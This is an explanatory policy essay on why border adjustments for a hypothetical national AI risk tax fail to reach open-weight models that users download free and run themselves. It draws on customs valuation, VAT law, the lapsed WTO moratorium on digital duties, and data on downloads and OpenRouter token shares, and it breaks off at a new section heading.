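# Open-weight AI models and the limits of border adjustment for AI risk taxes

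## What would a border adjustment for an AI risk tax do, and what are open weights?

An AI risk tax makes those who build or use artificial intelligence pay for the expected harm they impose on others. If a country adopts one alone, its residents can avoid it by buying the same AI service from a foreign provider that does not pay the tax. The standard remedy is a border adjustment, a charge on imports equal to the domestic tax. This can work for AI services that foreign companies sell. It is much less effective for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually for free, and run on their own machine, because people who do this are not buying an AI service that could be taxed.

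No country appears to levy an AI risk tax as of early December 2026, so the example here is hypothetical. Country T charges a 10% tax on paid AI use. People and firms in T use $10bn worth of AI a year, with all of it valued at the prices online services charge.

### Putting a price on harm

Economists call this kind of tax corrective, or Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Buyers and sellers weigh their own costs and benefits but have no reason to count harm to third parties. The tax adds the cost of that harm to the price, and its rate should equal the harm that one more unit does to others. If another $100 of AI use does $10 of expected harm to others, the tax should be $10. A customer who values the service at $130 will still buy it at $110. A customer who values it at $104 will stop buying, as they should, because their $4 benefit came with $10 of harm to others.

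A percentage levy like Country T's is a crude version of this. The levy is the same on $100 of translation as on $100 of help breaking into a computer network. If competition halves the price of a query, the levy on it also halves, even though the harm stays the same.

The larger difficulty is estimating the harm. A regulator can study the damage from a pollutant's past emissions, but much of the harm people fear from AI has not happened yet, and well-informed people disagree about how likely it is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models how that disagreement affects a tax. The model has one developer, N households and two periods. The developer can sell licences to everyone at once, or sell to a small group as a test and then decide whether to release the product fully. Each licence does an expected harm h to every household and to the developer.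 Without a tax, the developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the product if a household will pay more than h for a licence. Release is good for society only if a licence is worth more than (N + 1) × h. A tax of N × h per licence makes the developer account for the harm to households as well, provided that everyone agrees on h.

Suppose society and the developer disagree about how much harm a product will do. A thousand households would each pay $50 for a licence, and society expects each licence to do 8 cents of harm to each person. That is about $80 of harm per licence, which exceeds the $50 a household would pay, so the product should stay off the market. The developer expects only 2 cents of harm per person, or about $20 per licence. If the government bills the developer afterwards for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay about $20 per licence and releases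 the product. A developer that expected no harm would expect no bill, so the tax would not restrain it at all.

A charge fixed in advance at society's estimate of the harm works better. A charge of $80 a licence makes the developer hold back, whatever it privately believes. In the long run only a small error remains, because the developer still misjudges the share of harm that falls on itself. The larger problem is in the testing period, when an optimistic developer overrates the chance that a test will end in a profitable release and so tests on too many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on the developer's own beliefs and charge optimists more, which would give every developer a reason to feign pessimism. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that it is better for a regulator to set the size of the test and then approve the product or order its withdrawal.

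Their result is often more damaging to liability after the fact than to a levy like Country T's, which fixes the charge in advance. But T's government still needs a defensible figure for h, and nobody has one. Their model also assumes that the tax falls on licences sold and that the regulator can reverse a release. Neither assumption holds for open weights, because a developer that gives its AI model away sells no licences and cannot recall the copies.

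### Leakage and the charge at the border

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax which sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base, so the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. For a risk tax, a shrinking base is a good sign if the risky use has stopped, but that use may only have moved. Leakage is the shift of a taxed activity, or of its harm, to places or forms that the tax does not reach. The country loses revenue, and the harm continues.

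The worry that companies will move to avoid a tax is already part of the debate about taxing data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to move their computing to the jurisdiction with the lowest rates. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, raised the same objection to two Senate proposals that would end a tax break for US data centres. Neither proposal would apply to data centres abroad.

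Because Country T taxes use, it can still tax a provider that moves its machines overseas and keeps selling to customers in T, since those sales become imports. Suppose a domestic provider charges $100 for a month of access to its model and owes $10 in tax, while a foreign provider sells the same hosted service for $100. Without a border adjustment, the foreign provider owes nothing, and the domestic provider must either raise its price to $110 and lose customers or absorb the $10 and lose margin. With the adjustment, the foreign provider also owes $10, so buyers gain nothing by switching to it.

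Value-added taxes have long applied to imports this way, and the European Union now applies a similar charge to the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. Some schemes also refund the tax on exports so domestic firms can compete abroad. The case for a refund is weak for AI risk, because someone can easily use an exported service to commit fraud or launch a cyberattack against people in the exporting country.

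The charge on the foreign provider requires a sale, a price and someone the tax authority can make pay. All three exist for any AI service that a company sells across a border. The sale is the chargeable event, which makes the tax due, and the 10% applies to the price. A foreign company with many customers in T will usually register and file to protect its business there. If it does not, T can require the company's business customers to pay the tax themselves, as many countries do under value-added tax. Collection would be imperfect, especially from small providers that sell to individuals.

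### Weights, training and inference

A modern language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, repeatedly comparing its predictions with the words that came next and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. According to Faivre and Cen, developers trained GPT-3 on roughly 240 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and the later Llama 3, whose weights Meta released, on 15 trillion.

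Inference is the use of the finished weights to answer a user's request. Software runs the request through the network and produces a reply one token at a time. Training a given version takes a large data centre but happens only once, whereas inference happens every time someone uses the model. The hardware needed for inference depends mostly on the number of weights. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. Users often compress them to about half a byte each, and an ordinary laptop can run the resulting file of about 4 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up around 500 gigabytes even after such compression and needs a server with several specialised chips.

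After training, a model is a file. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on machines it controls and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. The open-weight developer may still keep the training data and code private, which is why "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Many copies can end up with people the developer has never heard of.

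A tax authority needs to know who runs the inference and what, if anything, the user pays for. There are four common arrangements. In a closed hosted service, the developer or a cloud company working with it runs the model, and customers pay by subscription or by the token. A cloud company can also download an open model and sell access to it in the same way. A firm can self-host, running a downloaded model on hardware it owns or rents and paying no one for the model. An individual can run a small model on a laptop or phone. Country T's $10bn divides among these arrangements as follows, with services hosted abroad on a separate line.

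| How people in Country T use AI | What they pay for | Yearly value at hosted prices |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from domestic providers | Access to the model | $6bn |
| Services hosted abroad | Access to the model | $1.5bn |
| Open models that domestic clouds host for pay | Access to the model | $1.2bn |
| Open models that firms host themselves | Hardware or machine time, electricity, staff | $1bn |
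| Models on personal devices | The device and its electricity | $0.3bn |

The levy raises $720m from the two kinds of domestic hosted service, and the border adjustment adds $150m. The other $1.3bn of use involves no sale of model access, so the 10% levy has nothing to apply to, whether the weights were downloaded from a server in T or from one overseas. Whether use is taxed also doesn't depend on how risky it is. A bank that pays a cloud company to run an open model owes the levy, but it would owe nothing if it downloaded the same weights and got the same answers to the same questions on its own servers.

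### Where AI tax policy stands

Lawmakers proposed many AI taxes in 2026, mostly for reasons other than risk. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options for the United States into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, plus general tax reforms. The aims in Ramzanali's summary include raising revenue, making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power, but not addressing harm that the models themselves might do. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, do treat the harms of AI as a reason to tax it, but they mainly mean lost jobs and environmental damage.

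The bills in Congress fit that description. H.R. 10044, a House bill from August, would tax tokens or AI revenue at a rate that rises with unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, paid in company shares, that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Senator Ron Wyden's draft plan includes a tax on the gross receipts of US data centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres above one megawatt. Leddy reports that Salinas projects it would raise $1.76bn a year. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. At state level, Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centre electricity use. *California will tax downloaded software for the first time* (Stan, 2026) reports that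 the state's new budget extends sales tax to prewritten software that people download, which should bring in $900m. That tax applies to software sales generally and isn't specific to AI.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a tax of 3% of the revenue from model use, and Gabriel Weinberg said his search company, DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10% tax on tokens, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Country T's 10% is therefore at the upper end of what people in the industry have suggested, though neither executive derived his figure from an estimate of harm.

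Europe's nearest equivalent is a 3% levy on certain digital turnover, which negotiators are considering to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It would apply to companies with at least €50m of digital-services turnover in the EU and more than €750m worldwide, and talks on the directive should come in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*. In November 2026 Donald Trump threatened to tax US companies for building AI data centres abroad, but IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) found no details of the tax and no legal authority for it.

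Proposals that start from safety are rarer and come from academics. Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would rework companies' existing research tax credits to reward work on AI safety. They would add escalating tax penalties for developers that do not comply, with the proceeds going to public safety research. They would also add credits for customers of safe AI, though these would still depend on a purchase.

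A tax that isn't aimed at risk has the same gap, because it also has to be levied on something. For example, an insurer in the United States might replace its claims clerks with a downloaded model running on a few of its own servers. This is the kind of job loss that H.R. 10044's sponsors want to tax, yet the insurer has bought no tokens and no AI company has earned any revenue from it. The servers draw far less than a megawatt, so Salinas's electricity tax would miss them too. A government that wanted only money could accept some of this and tax the large sellers, who have most of the money, but one that wants to reduce harm has to care about the insurer's servers in proportion to what the model on them can do.

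## Why does a free download leave a border charge nothing to attach to?

Suppose an engineering firm in Country T wants a model to check technical drawings. An employee finds one that a foreign developer has published on a model hub, a site that stores and distributes weights, and downloads the 140-gigabyte file. The firm copies the file to its own server, and staff use the model every day for two years. The firm pays the developer nothing, and the developer learns at most that someone downloaded a copy.

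To tax this download, T's law needs a chargeable event, a value to apply the rate to, a liable person whom the tax authority can reach, and a place, meaning a rule that ties the event to T rather than another country. If the same firm buys a month of access to a foreign-hosted model for $1,000, the invoice supplies nearly all of these, because it records a $1,000 sale by a named seller to a customer with an address in T. The download supplies fewer of them than that purchase or an ordinary shipment of steel.

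| | Steel shipped to T | Hosted AI service bought from abroad | Free weights downloaded from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeable event | Goods enter the country | A sale | A file transfer, with no sale |
| Value | The price, the weight or the carbon emitted | The price | No price |
| Liable person | The importer, who files a declaration | The seller, or the business customer | A user who files nothing |
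| Place | A port or border post | The customer's address | An internet address, at best |

The event is the easiest of the four to fix, because a legislature could write "downloading a model" into a statute. The place is harder to establish. Hubs can deliver large files from servers in many countries, so the firm's copy may come from a machine inside T that received it weeks earlier, and a user can easily appear to be somewhere else. The value and the liable person are the hardest to establish. Governments already tax imports through customs duty and value-added tax, and both systems usually rely on a sale to identify the value and the liable person.

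### Customs duty

Customs duties apply to goods, and most are a percentage of the goods' value. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII* makes "transaction value" the primary basis for calculating that value. The US International Trade Administration describes transaction value as the price actually paid or payable when the goods are sold for export.

Customs officials then add some costs that the price leaves out, including royalties and licence fees that the buyer must pay as a condition of the sale. If a machine costs $10,000 and the buyer also has to pay $1,000 to the owner of a patent in it, the customs value is $11,000, and a 5% duty comes to $550. For software this addition could matter a great deal, since most of what a buyer pays for is the licence. But the licence on the engineering firm's model costs nothing, so there is nothing to add. (Some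 open-weight developers do charge large commercial users, and those fees are a price like any other.)

Goods can be subject to duty even when the importer pays nothing for them. When a foreign manufacturer sends a machine as a gift, there is no sale price, so officials work through a list of substitutes. They look for the price of identical or similar goods sold to the same country, then the price at which the importer resells the goods, less the usual costs and margin, and then the cost of production plus a normal profit.

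None of these methods works well for weights. Everyone else gets the same file free, the nearest rival model may well be free too, and the firm isn't going to resell its copy. That leaves the cost of production. Making one more copy costs only a little bandwidth. If the developer spent $50m on training, each copy's share of that is $50,000 if a thousand people download the model and $50 if a million do, and nobody knows the final number at the time of the first download.

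Customs authorities faced a milder version of this problem long before AI, when a tape worth a few dollars could carry a program worth thousands. Under a decision dated 24 September 1984 in the WCO's *Decisions taken by the Committee on Customs Valuation*, countries could choose to value such imports by the carrier medium alone, ignoring the software on it. According to an EU legal act reproduced by Lexploria, the reason was that experience had shown the existing treatment was not helping world trade.

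National practices then diverged. U.S. Customs valued software at the value of its carrier, while the Australian Border Force told importers they had been wrong to leave the software out. Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation looks to update decision* (2014) reports that Uruguay asked for the 1984 decision to be updated in 2014, pointing out that customs might value a program at $5 on a CD-ROM and $1,000 on a USB key. The values differed because the decision did not treat devices containing semiconductor chips as carrier media.

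Under the carrier method, if a developer mailed the engineering firm its model on a pair of Blu-ray discs, customs could tax only the few dollars the discs are worth. A download has no discs to tax. Officials could try to tax the data itself, but Japan's trade ministry, METI, warns that a duty based on transmission volume could be far above or far below the value of the content. For example, compression can shrink a model file to a quarter of its size, which would cut a per-gigabyte charge by three-quarters for nearly the same model. The charge on the compressed file would also be about the same as on a feature film of the same size.

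### The moratorium on digital duties, and its lapse

For most of the internet's commercial life, a political promise also stood in the way of a border charge. In May 1998, the WTO's members agreed to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed this moratorium at most of their ministerial conferences, roughly every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that the moratorium was never enforceable because the declarations were not part of the WTO's treaties, so no member could bring a dispute over a breach.

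Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered either. India, South Africa and Indonesia argued that it protected only the signal, the "bits and bytes", and left countries free to tax the content. A larger mixed group, including the EU, Japan and Britain, thought this reading would make the moratorium almost meaningless, because the value of a downloaded film is in its content. The EU has also long held that some transmissions are services, to which customs duties do not apply.

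Indonesia acted on the narrow reading in 2018, when it created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically, with a rate of zero. Jose knows of no other member that has tried even this, and Indonesia has since promised the United States to remove the heading. So for years several governments believed they were entitled to tax digital content, but none collected any duties on it. Jose thinks practical difficulty probably did more than the moratorium to prevent these duties, and the Indonesian case supports that.

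The moratorium lapsed in March 2026, when members failed to agree on an extension at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States wanted nearly five years, to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two. Members had restored the moratorium after two earlier lapses, which followed failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. They had not restored it again by October, when the WTO's General Council met without reaching a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

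Many countries have kept the ban by other means. Jose counts 23 members, including the United States, that promised not to charge one another such duties from 8 May 2026. In several recent bilateral tariff deals with the United States, the trading partner made a permanent commitment of the same kind. Britain and Switzerland included one in the trade agreement they concluded in July, as Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom and Switzerland concluded negotiations on Free Trade Agreement* records.

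The broadest replacement is the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which 67 WTO members decided in March to bring into force among themselves. The group includes the EU, China and Japan, but not the United States, India or Brazil. The agreement's text accompanies the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Article 11 uses the broad reading, in which an electronic transmission includes its content, and prohibits customs duties on transmissions between people in different member countries.

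The agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. It takes effect 30 days after the 45th member deposits its acceptance, and participants were aiming for mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). In July, the European Commission asked EU governments to approve it (*Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement*, 2026). Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

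The e-commerce deal's status within the WTO is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported on the dispute in July. By October, opponents were still blocking the deal's recognition as a WTO agreement, and the United States was contesting the director-general's right to receive the acceptances, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

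Whether Country T may put a customs duty on downloaded weights therefore depends on what other agreements it has signed. If it has not separately promised to forgo such duties, the lapse has removed an obstacle, and T could announce a 10% duty on imported models. Its customs service would then have to decide what the dutiable product is, what it is worth, when it is imported, where it originated and how to collect the duty. Jose lists all of these as unsolved. METI points out that even between two countries with a trade agreement, it is difficult to establish whether a transmission started in the partner country. Even if T solved these problems, a 10% duty on the engineering firm's download would raise nothing, because the download is free.

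The lapse also matters less to T than it might seem, because the levy in this example is not a customs duty. Article 11 expressly leaves countries free to charge internal taxes on electronic transmissions that comply with WTO rules. A country that joined the agreement could still tax AI services, as long as it did not treat foreign providers worse than domestic ones. T's border adjustment for hosted services was fairly safe legally under the moratorium and still is.

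### Value-added tax

Value-added tax (VAT) is a better model for taxing AI services, since it covers services as well as goods and does not need a border post. When a business buys a service from a foreign supplier, EU law usually treats the sale as taking place where the customer is. The customer must then account for the tax under a rule called the reverse charge. If the engineering firm bought a month of hosted access for $1,000 under a 20% VAT, it would enter $200 of tax on its own return. Most firms deduct the same $200 on the same return, so the tax costs them nothing, but a bank or hospital that cannot deduct VAT has to pay it.

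T could use the same mechanism for its AI levy, without the deduction. The firm would report the $1,000 purchase and pay $100, and the foreign provider would not have to deal with T's tax office. For sales to consumers, the EU makes the supplier register and charge the tax. Suppliers use evidence such as billing addresses and bank details to work out where the customer lives.

The reverse charge settles who is liable, since the customer is inside the country and keeps books, but it doesn't provide a value to tax. A firm that downloads a free model has no invoice to record. A government could require the firm to report the download anyway, but the amount paid would be zero.

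VAT law leads to the same result for a different reason. A service is normally taxable only if someone supplies it for consideration, meaning something given in return that is directly linked to the service. In the 1994 Tolsma case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch barrel organ player owed no VAT on the coins he collected in the street, because passers-by had not asked for the music or agreed to pay for it, and gave whatever they liked. A developer that puts weights on a public page is in much the same position, and a user's donation probably wouldn't change that.

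EU law treats some free supplies as sales by exception, mainly to stop a business from buying things free of VAT and then diverting them to private use. These exceptions don't fit a company that gives weights away to attract customers or build its reputation, because those are business purposes. They also put the tax on the giver, who in this case is abroad.

### Could the user be paying with data?

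The best reply to this is that users often give something in return for "free" digital products. VAT has always covered barter. If a plumber fixes an accountant's sink in exchange for a tax return, both have made taxable supplies, and each has to put a value on what they received. Italy has applied this reasoning to social media, arguing that users exchange their personal data for a free account. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the Italian tax authorities were claiming about €888m from Meta, about €140m from LinkedIn and €12.5m from X. The companies contested the claims.

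The theory has some merit. Meta's users agree to terms that let the company use their data, and the company earns billions by selling advertising based on it. An EU consumer-protection directive of 2019 already covers contracts in which people provide personal data instead of money. An assessor valuing the data can at least start from the advertising revenue. If the €888m bill is all tax and no penalties, Italy's 22% VAT rate implies that the data were worth about €4bn.

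The requirement of a direct link between a service and what is given for it counts against treating users' data as payment. Someone who posts ten times a day and someone who never posts get the same account on the same terms, so it is hard to say what either gave in return. The EU's VAT Committee, an advisory body of national officials, concluded in 2018 that exchanging a service for data is not a taxable transaction if the service is open to everyone on the same terms, however much data they provide.

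Even if Italy is right, its argument depends on facts that don't hold for an anonymous download. A social network knows who its users are and collects their data for as long as they use the service. The engineering firm runs the model on its own server, which need not have an internet connection, so every drawing the staff feed into it stays in the building. This privacy is one reason firms choose to run models themselves. The developer may receive a download count from the hub, but it's difficult to call that payment by the firm, let alone put a price on it.

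Some free downloads come closer to being a sale. Meta, for example, has required people to give a name and contact details before downloading its Llama models, and its licences have required companies that build products on them to display the Llama name. Contact details and publicity both have value, so a determined tax authority could argue that they are consideration for the download.

The sums would be tiny, though. If a company's contact details are worth $20 to the developer as a sales lead, T's 10% levy on the exchange is $2, even if the company then gets $1m worth of use out of the model. A tax on what the developer received would not depend on how much the company used the model, or on any harm that followed. People who objected to the $2 could often get the same weights from someone who had already downloaded them and didn't ask for contact details.

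### Steel has to cross the border every time

The EU's carbon border charge is the closest working example of a border adjustment aimed at harm. An importer that brings in more than a small quantity of steel each year must report the carbon dioxide emitted in making it and buy certificates at a price tied to the EU's own carbon market. The charge is being phased in over several years. Once it applies in full, an importer of 100 tonnes of steel, with two tonnes of emissions per tonne, would need 200 certificates. At €80 each, these would cost €16,000, minus any carbon price already paid abroad.

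This charge does not depend on the price of the steel, so the importer would owe the same €16,000 even if a foreign mill gave its steel away. T could try to copy this by replacing its ad valorem levy, a percentage of the price, with a specific levy, a fixed sum per unit. The charge on a free download would then no longer be zero, but the levy would need a unit that rises and falls with the harm, and the number of imported files does not.

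A builder who wants to put up twice as many steel frames has to import about twice as much steel and pay about twice the charge. The engineering firm can put its model on a second server, or a hundredth, by copying a file it already has. If the licence allows it, the firm can also pass copies to its subsidiaries and suppliers, and none of these copies has to cross a border. In principle, all of T's $1.3bn of self-run use could come from one imported copy of each model. A charge per file would be the same for a student who tries a model once and a company that runs it around the clock. If the charge were large enough to matter to the company, it would also give everyone a good reason to get a copy from someone who already has one.

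The timing of the harm also differs. The emissions from making a tonne of steel have already happened when it reaches the port, and in principle someone can measure them at the mill. What the builder later does with the steel doesn't change the figure. With a model, most of the harm that a risk tax is meant to price comes later, from what people do with it. A customs officer with a perfect description of the engineering firm's file would still not know whether the firm would use it to check drawings or write fraudulent emails, or how many, and even an honest importer could not fill in the form.

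### A levy on AI revenue needs revenue

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, tests a common objection to AI taxes, that a levy on providers just makes foreign AI more attractive. The paper uses a computer model of an economy, loosely based on Britain, that relies on AI owned abroad. The foreign owner charges well above its costs. The excess, which economists call a rent, comes to about 13% of the country's output and leaves the country as a licence fee. Ordinary corporate tax collects little of it because the fee is a deductible expense.

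A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country does much better, raising about 3.7% of output. When Wossnig cuts the share of servers located at home from 100% to 20%, the levy still raises 3.7%. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from how the tax is defined, since it falls on value recognised in the country where the customers are, regardless of where the servers are. The result is still useful for Country T, whose border adjustment works the same way.

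The simulated owner can do better by booking part of the licence fee through a company in a low-tax country than by moving servers. In a version of the simulation with several taxes in place at once, making the owner more willing to do this cuts the government's tax revenue from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Governments have rules against this familiar kind of tax avoidance, and they can at least start from a customer's actual payment and argue about who received it.

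The downloaded model involves no such payment. A 10% levy that raises 3.7% of output must have a base of about 37% of output, and the simulation assumes that the tax authority can see all of it. No firm in the simulation downloads weights and runs them without buying anything. Open weights appear only as competition that lowers the owner's markup, and Wossnig sets the strength of that competition by hand. At full strength, it eliminates the rent, so there is, in Wossnig's words, "nothing left to tax".

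In the simulation, the country loses the revenue but also stops paying rent to the foreign owner, who would have used it to buy domestic companies. Foreigners end up owning about 69% of the country's capital without competition or a levy, but that share falls towards zero with full competition. A finance ministry might reasonably accept that trade-off. However, a risk tax is meant to reduce risk, and cheaper AI does not help with that unless people also use less AI or use it more safely.

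## How much AI use could pass through the gap?

Country T's levy reaches open models that cloud companies host for pay, but misses self-hosting and use on personal devices. Nobody appears to have measured either for a real country. Most figures people quote about open models are counts of downloads, which happen before any use, or of tokens processed by hosting companies, which a levy can mostly reach.

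### Downloads

The best download data come from Hugging Face, the largest model hub. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of them work at Hugging Face, so they could use internal records that are more precise than the hub's public counter. They found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models from individuals with no known affiliation (33.8%) and international online groups (23.8%).

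These percentages refer to the countries where the developers are. They give T's tax authority no idea how many models people in T downloaded.

Many downloads are also automated. Software tests may fetch the same model every time they run. The routine tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a small, outdated model called OPT-125M. To limit the effect of such repeats, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and left models more than a year old out of the country shares. Even so, a nightly test could count as 365 downloads over a year, while the engineering firm that downloads one model, copies it to a hundred servers and uses it constantly for two years counts as one download.

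The kind of model matters too. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, although a few very large models raised the average to about 20 billion. In a sample of the most popular models, text-generating models made up about a fifth of downloads that year. Many of the others do tasks such as sorting documents or recognising images, for which people in T would rarely buy a chatbot subscription.

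The best hint of local use in these data is the popularity of groups that repackage other developers' models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had more than 22% of recent downloads. LM Studio is a desktop program for running models, and MLX is software for Apple's chips, so many of those files probably ended up on personal computers, though how often anyone runs them is unknown.

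Cumulative totals are even harder to interpret. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. That total can only go up, and it includes old versions that nobody runs any more. It is also hard to reconcile with the stricter count, in which all models on Hugging Face had 2.2 billion downloads in five years and Qwen's own account had 4.6% of the recent ones. I suspect much of the difference comes from repeat downloads and other people's versions of Qwen, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

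### Tokens that pass through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can use hundreds of models through one account. They pay each developer's posted price plus a small fee, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, so its data at least measure use.

OpenRouter's token counts show a rapid shift towards open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% over the year and came close to 30% in some weeks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though their traffic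 nearly tripled. Six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the week to 22 November, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

A hosting company's server handles all of these requests, so none of this is self-hosting. Customers pay for most of them, so a levy like T's could reach most of this use. The exception is free hosted use, such as a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that ranked ninth in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, with 4.56 trillion tokens in a week.

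Token shares also exaggerate how much money open models take from closed ones. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, while open models cost $0.23. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens at the time and, according to an estimate cited by Longpre and colleagues, 95% of the revenue. The pattern was still visible in November 2026. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation, the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

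OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that it handled about 2% of the world's AI tokens in the spring of 2026, and they think developers and other sophisticated users are over-represented. That share has probably grown, since OpenRouter handled about 100 trillion tokens a month in May and about 200 trillion in a single week in November. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it leans towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, call the platform representative. I find the sceptics more convincing, because someone with a monthly ChatGPT subscription has little reason to use OpenRouter.

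The shares also change quickly. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reported in August that DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter use had grown from around 9% to nearly 20% since January. In the November week, two DeepSeek models alone had 38%. If a finance ministry estimated its tax base from one month's rankings, the estimate could be badly wrong by the next budget.

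Surveys could supply the missing data, but no public survey appears to measure how much of companies' AI use runs on their own hardware. Asking whether a company uses open models isn't enough, because a firm where one employee tried a model on a laptop would give the same answer as a bank that runs all its document processing on its own servers.

### The claim that 80% of startups use Chinese models

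About 16–24% of the startups pitching to a16z used Chinese open models, based on figures from Martin Casado, a partner at the firm. According to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, Casado told The Economist that 80% of the applicants using open models were using Chinese ones. He later clarified that only 20–30% of applicants used open models at all. The best-known statistic about companies and open models, that 80% of American startups use Chinese ones, wrongly applies his 80% figure to all startups.

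Ramaswamy and Perault, who also work at a16z, changed the claim further in April 2026, when they wrote that 80% of "developers building with open source tools" use Chinese ones. They kept the restriction to open-source users, which makes the number so high, but replaced applicants to one investor with developers in general.

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of the size of T's gap, because it counts companies rather than how much AI each one uses. It also doesn't separate startups that run the weights themselves from those that pay a host. Taboga cites a report that one startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. If a company in T made the same switch through a paid host, it would still owe the levy, but on a smaller bill.

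### How far open models trail closed ones

How much AI use could pass through the gap depends partly on what people can do with a model they run themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate, from October 2025. The difference in index scores was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

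Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The largest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in its training data, so the private results are probably closer to the gap a customer with an unusual task would notice. But the analysis covers only about 110 data points, so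 I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number of months.

These estimates are all for the best open models, which need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Since the best open models lag the frontier by four months, a home user would be up to about eight months behind them. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different periods.

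If the one-year figure still holds, a good gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best closed models of late 2025. Companies were already paying for those models to write software and answer customers' questions. Models of that level are also good enough for plenty of everyday work, such as summarising meetings or sorting emails.

People often pay for hosting even when they could run a model at home. Qwen4 35B A3B has about 35 billion weights, which compress to roughly 18 gigabytes and fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. OpenRouter listed the model as new in early December, and OpenRouter's customers had already run about 500 billion tokens through it in a week.

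### What it takes to run Kimi K3

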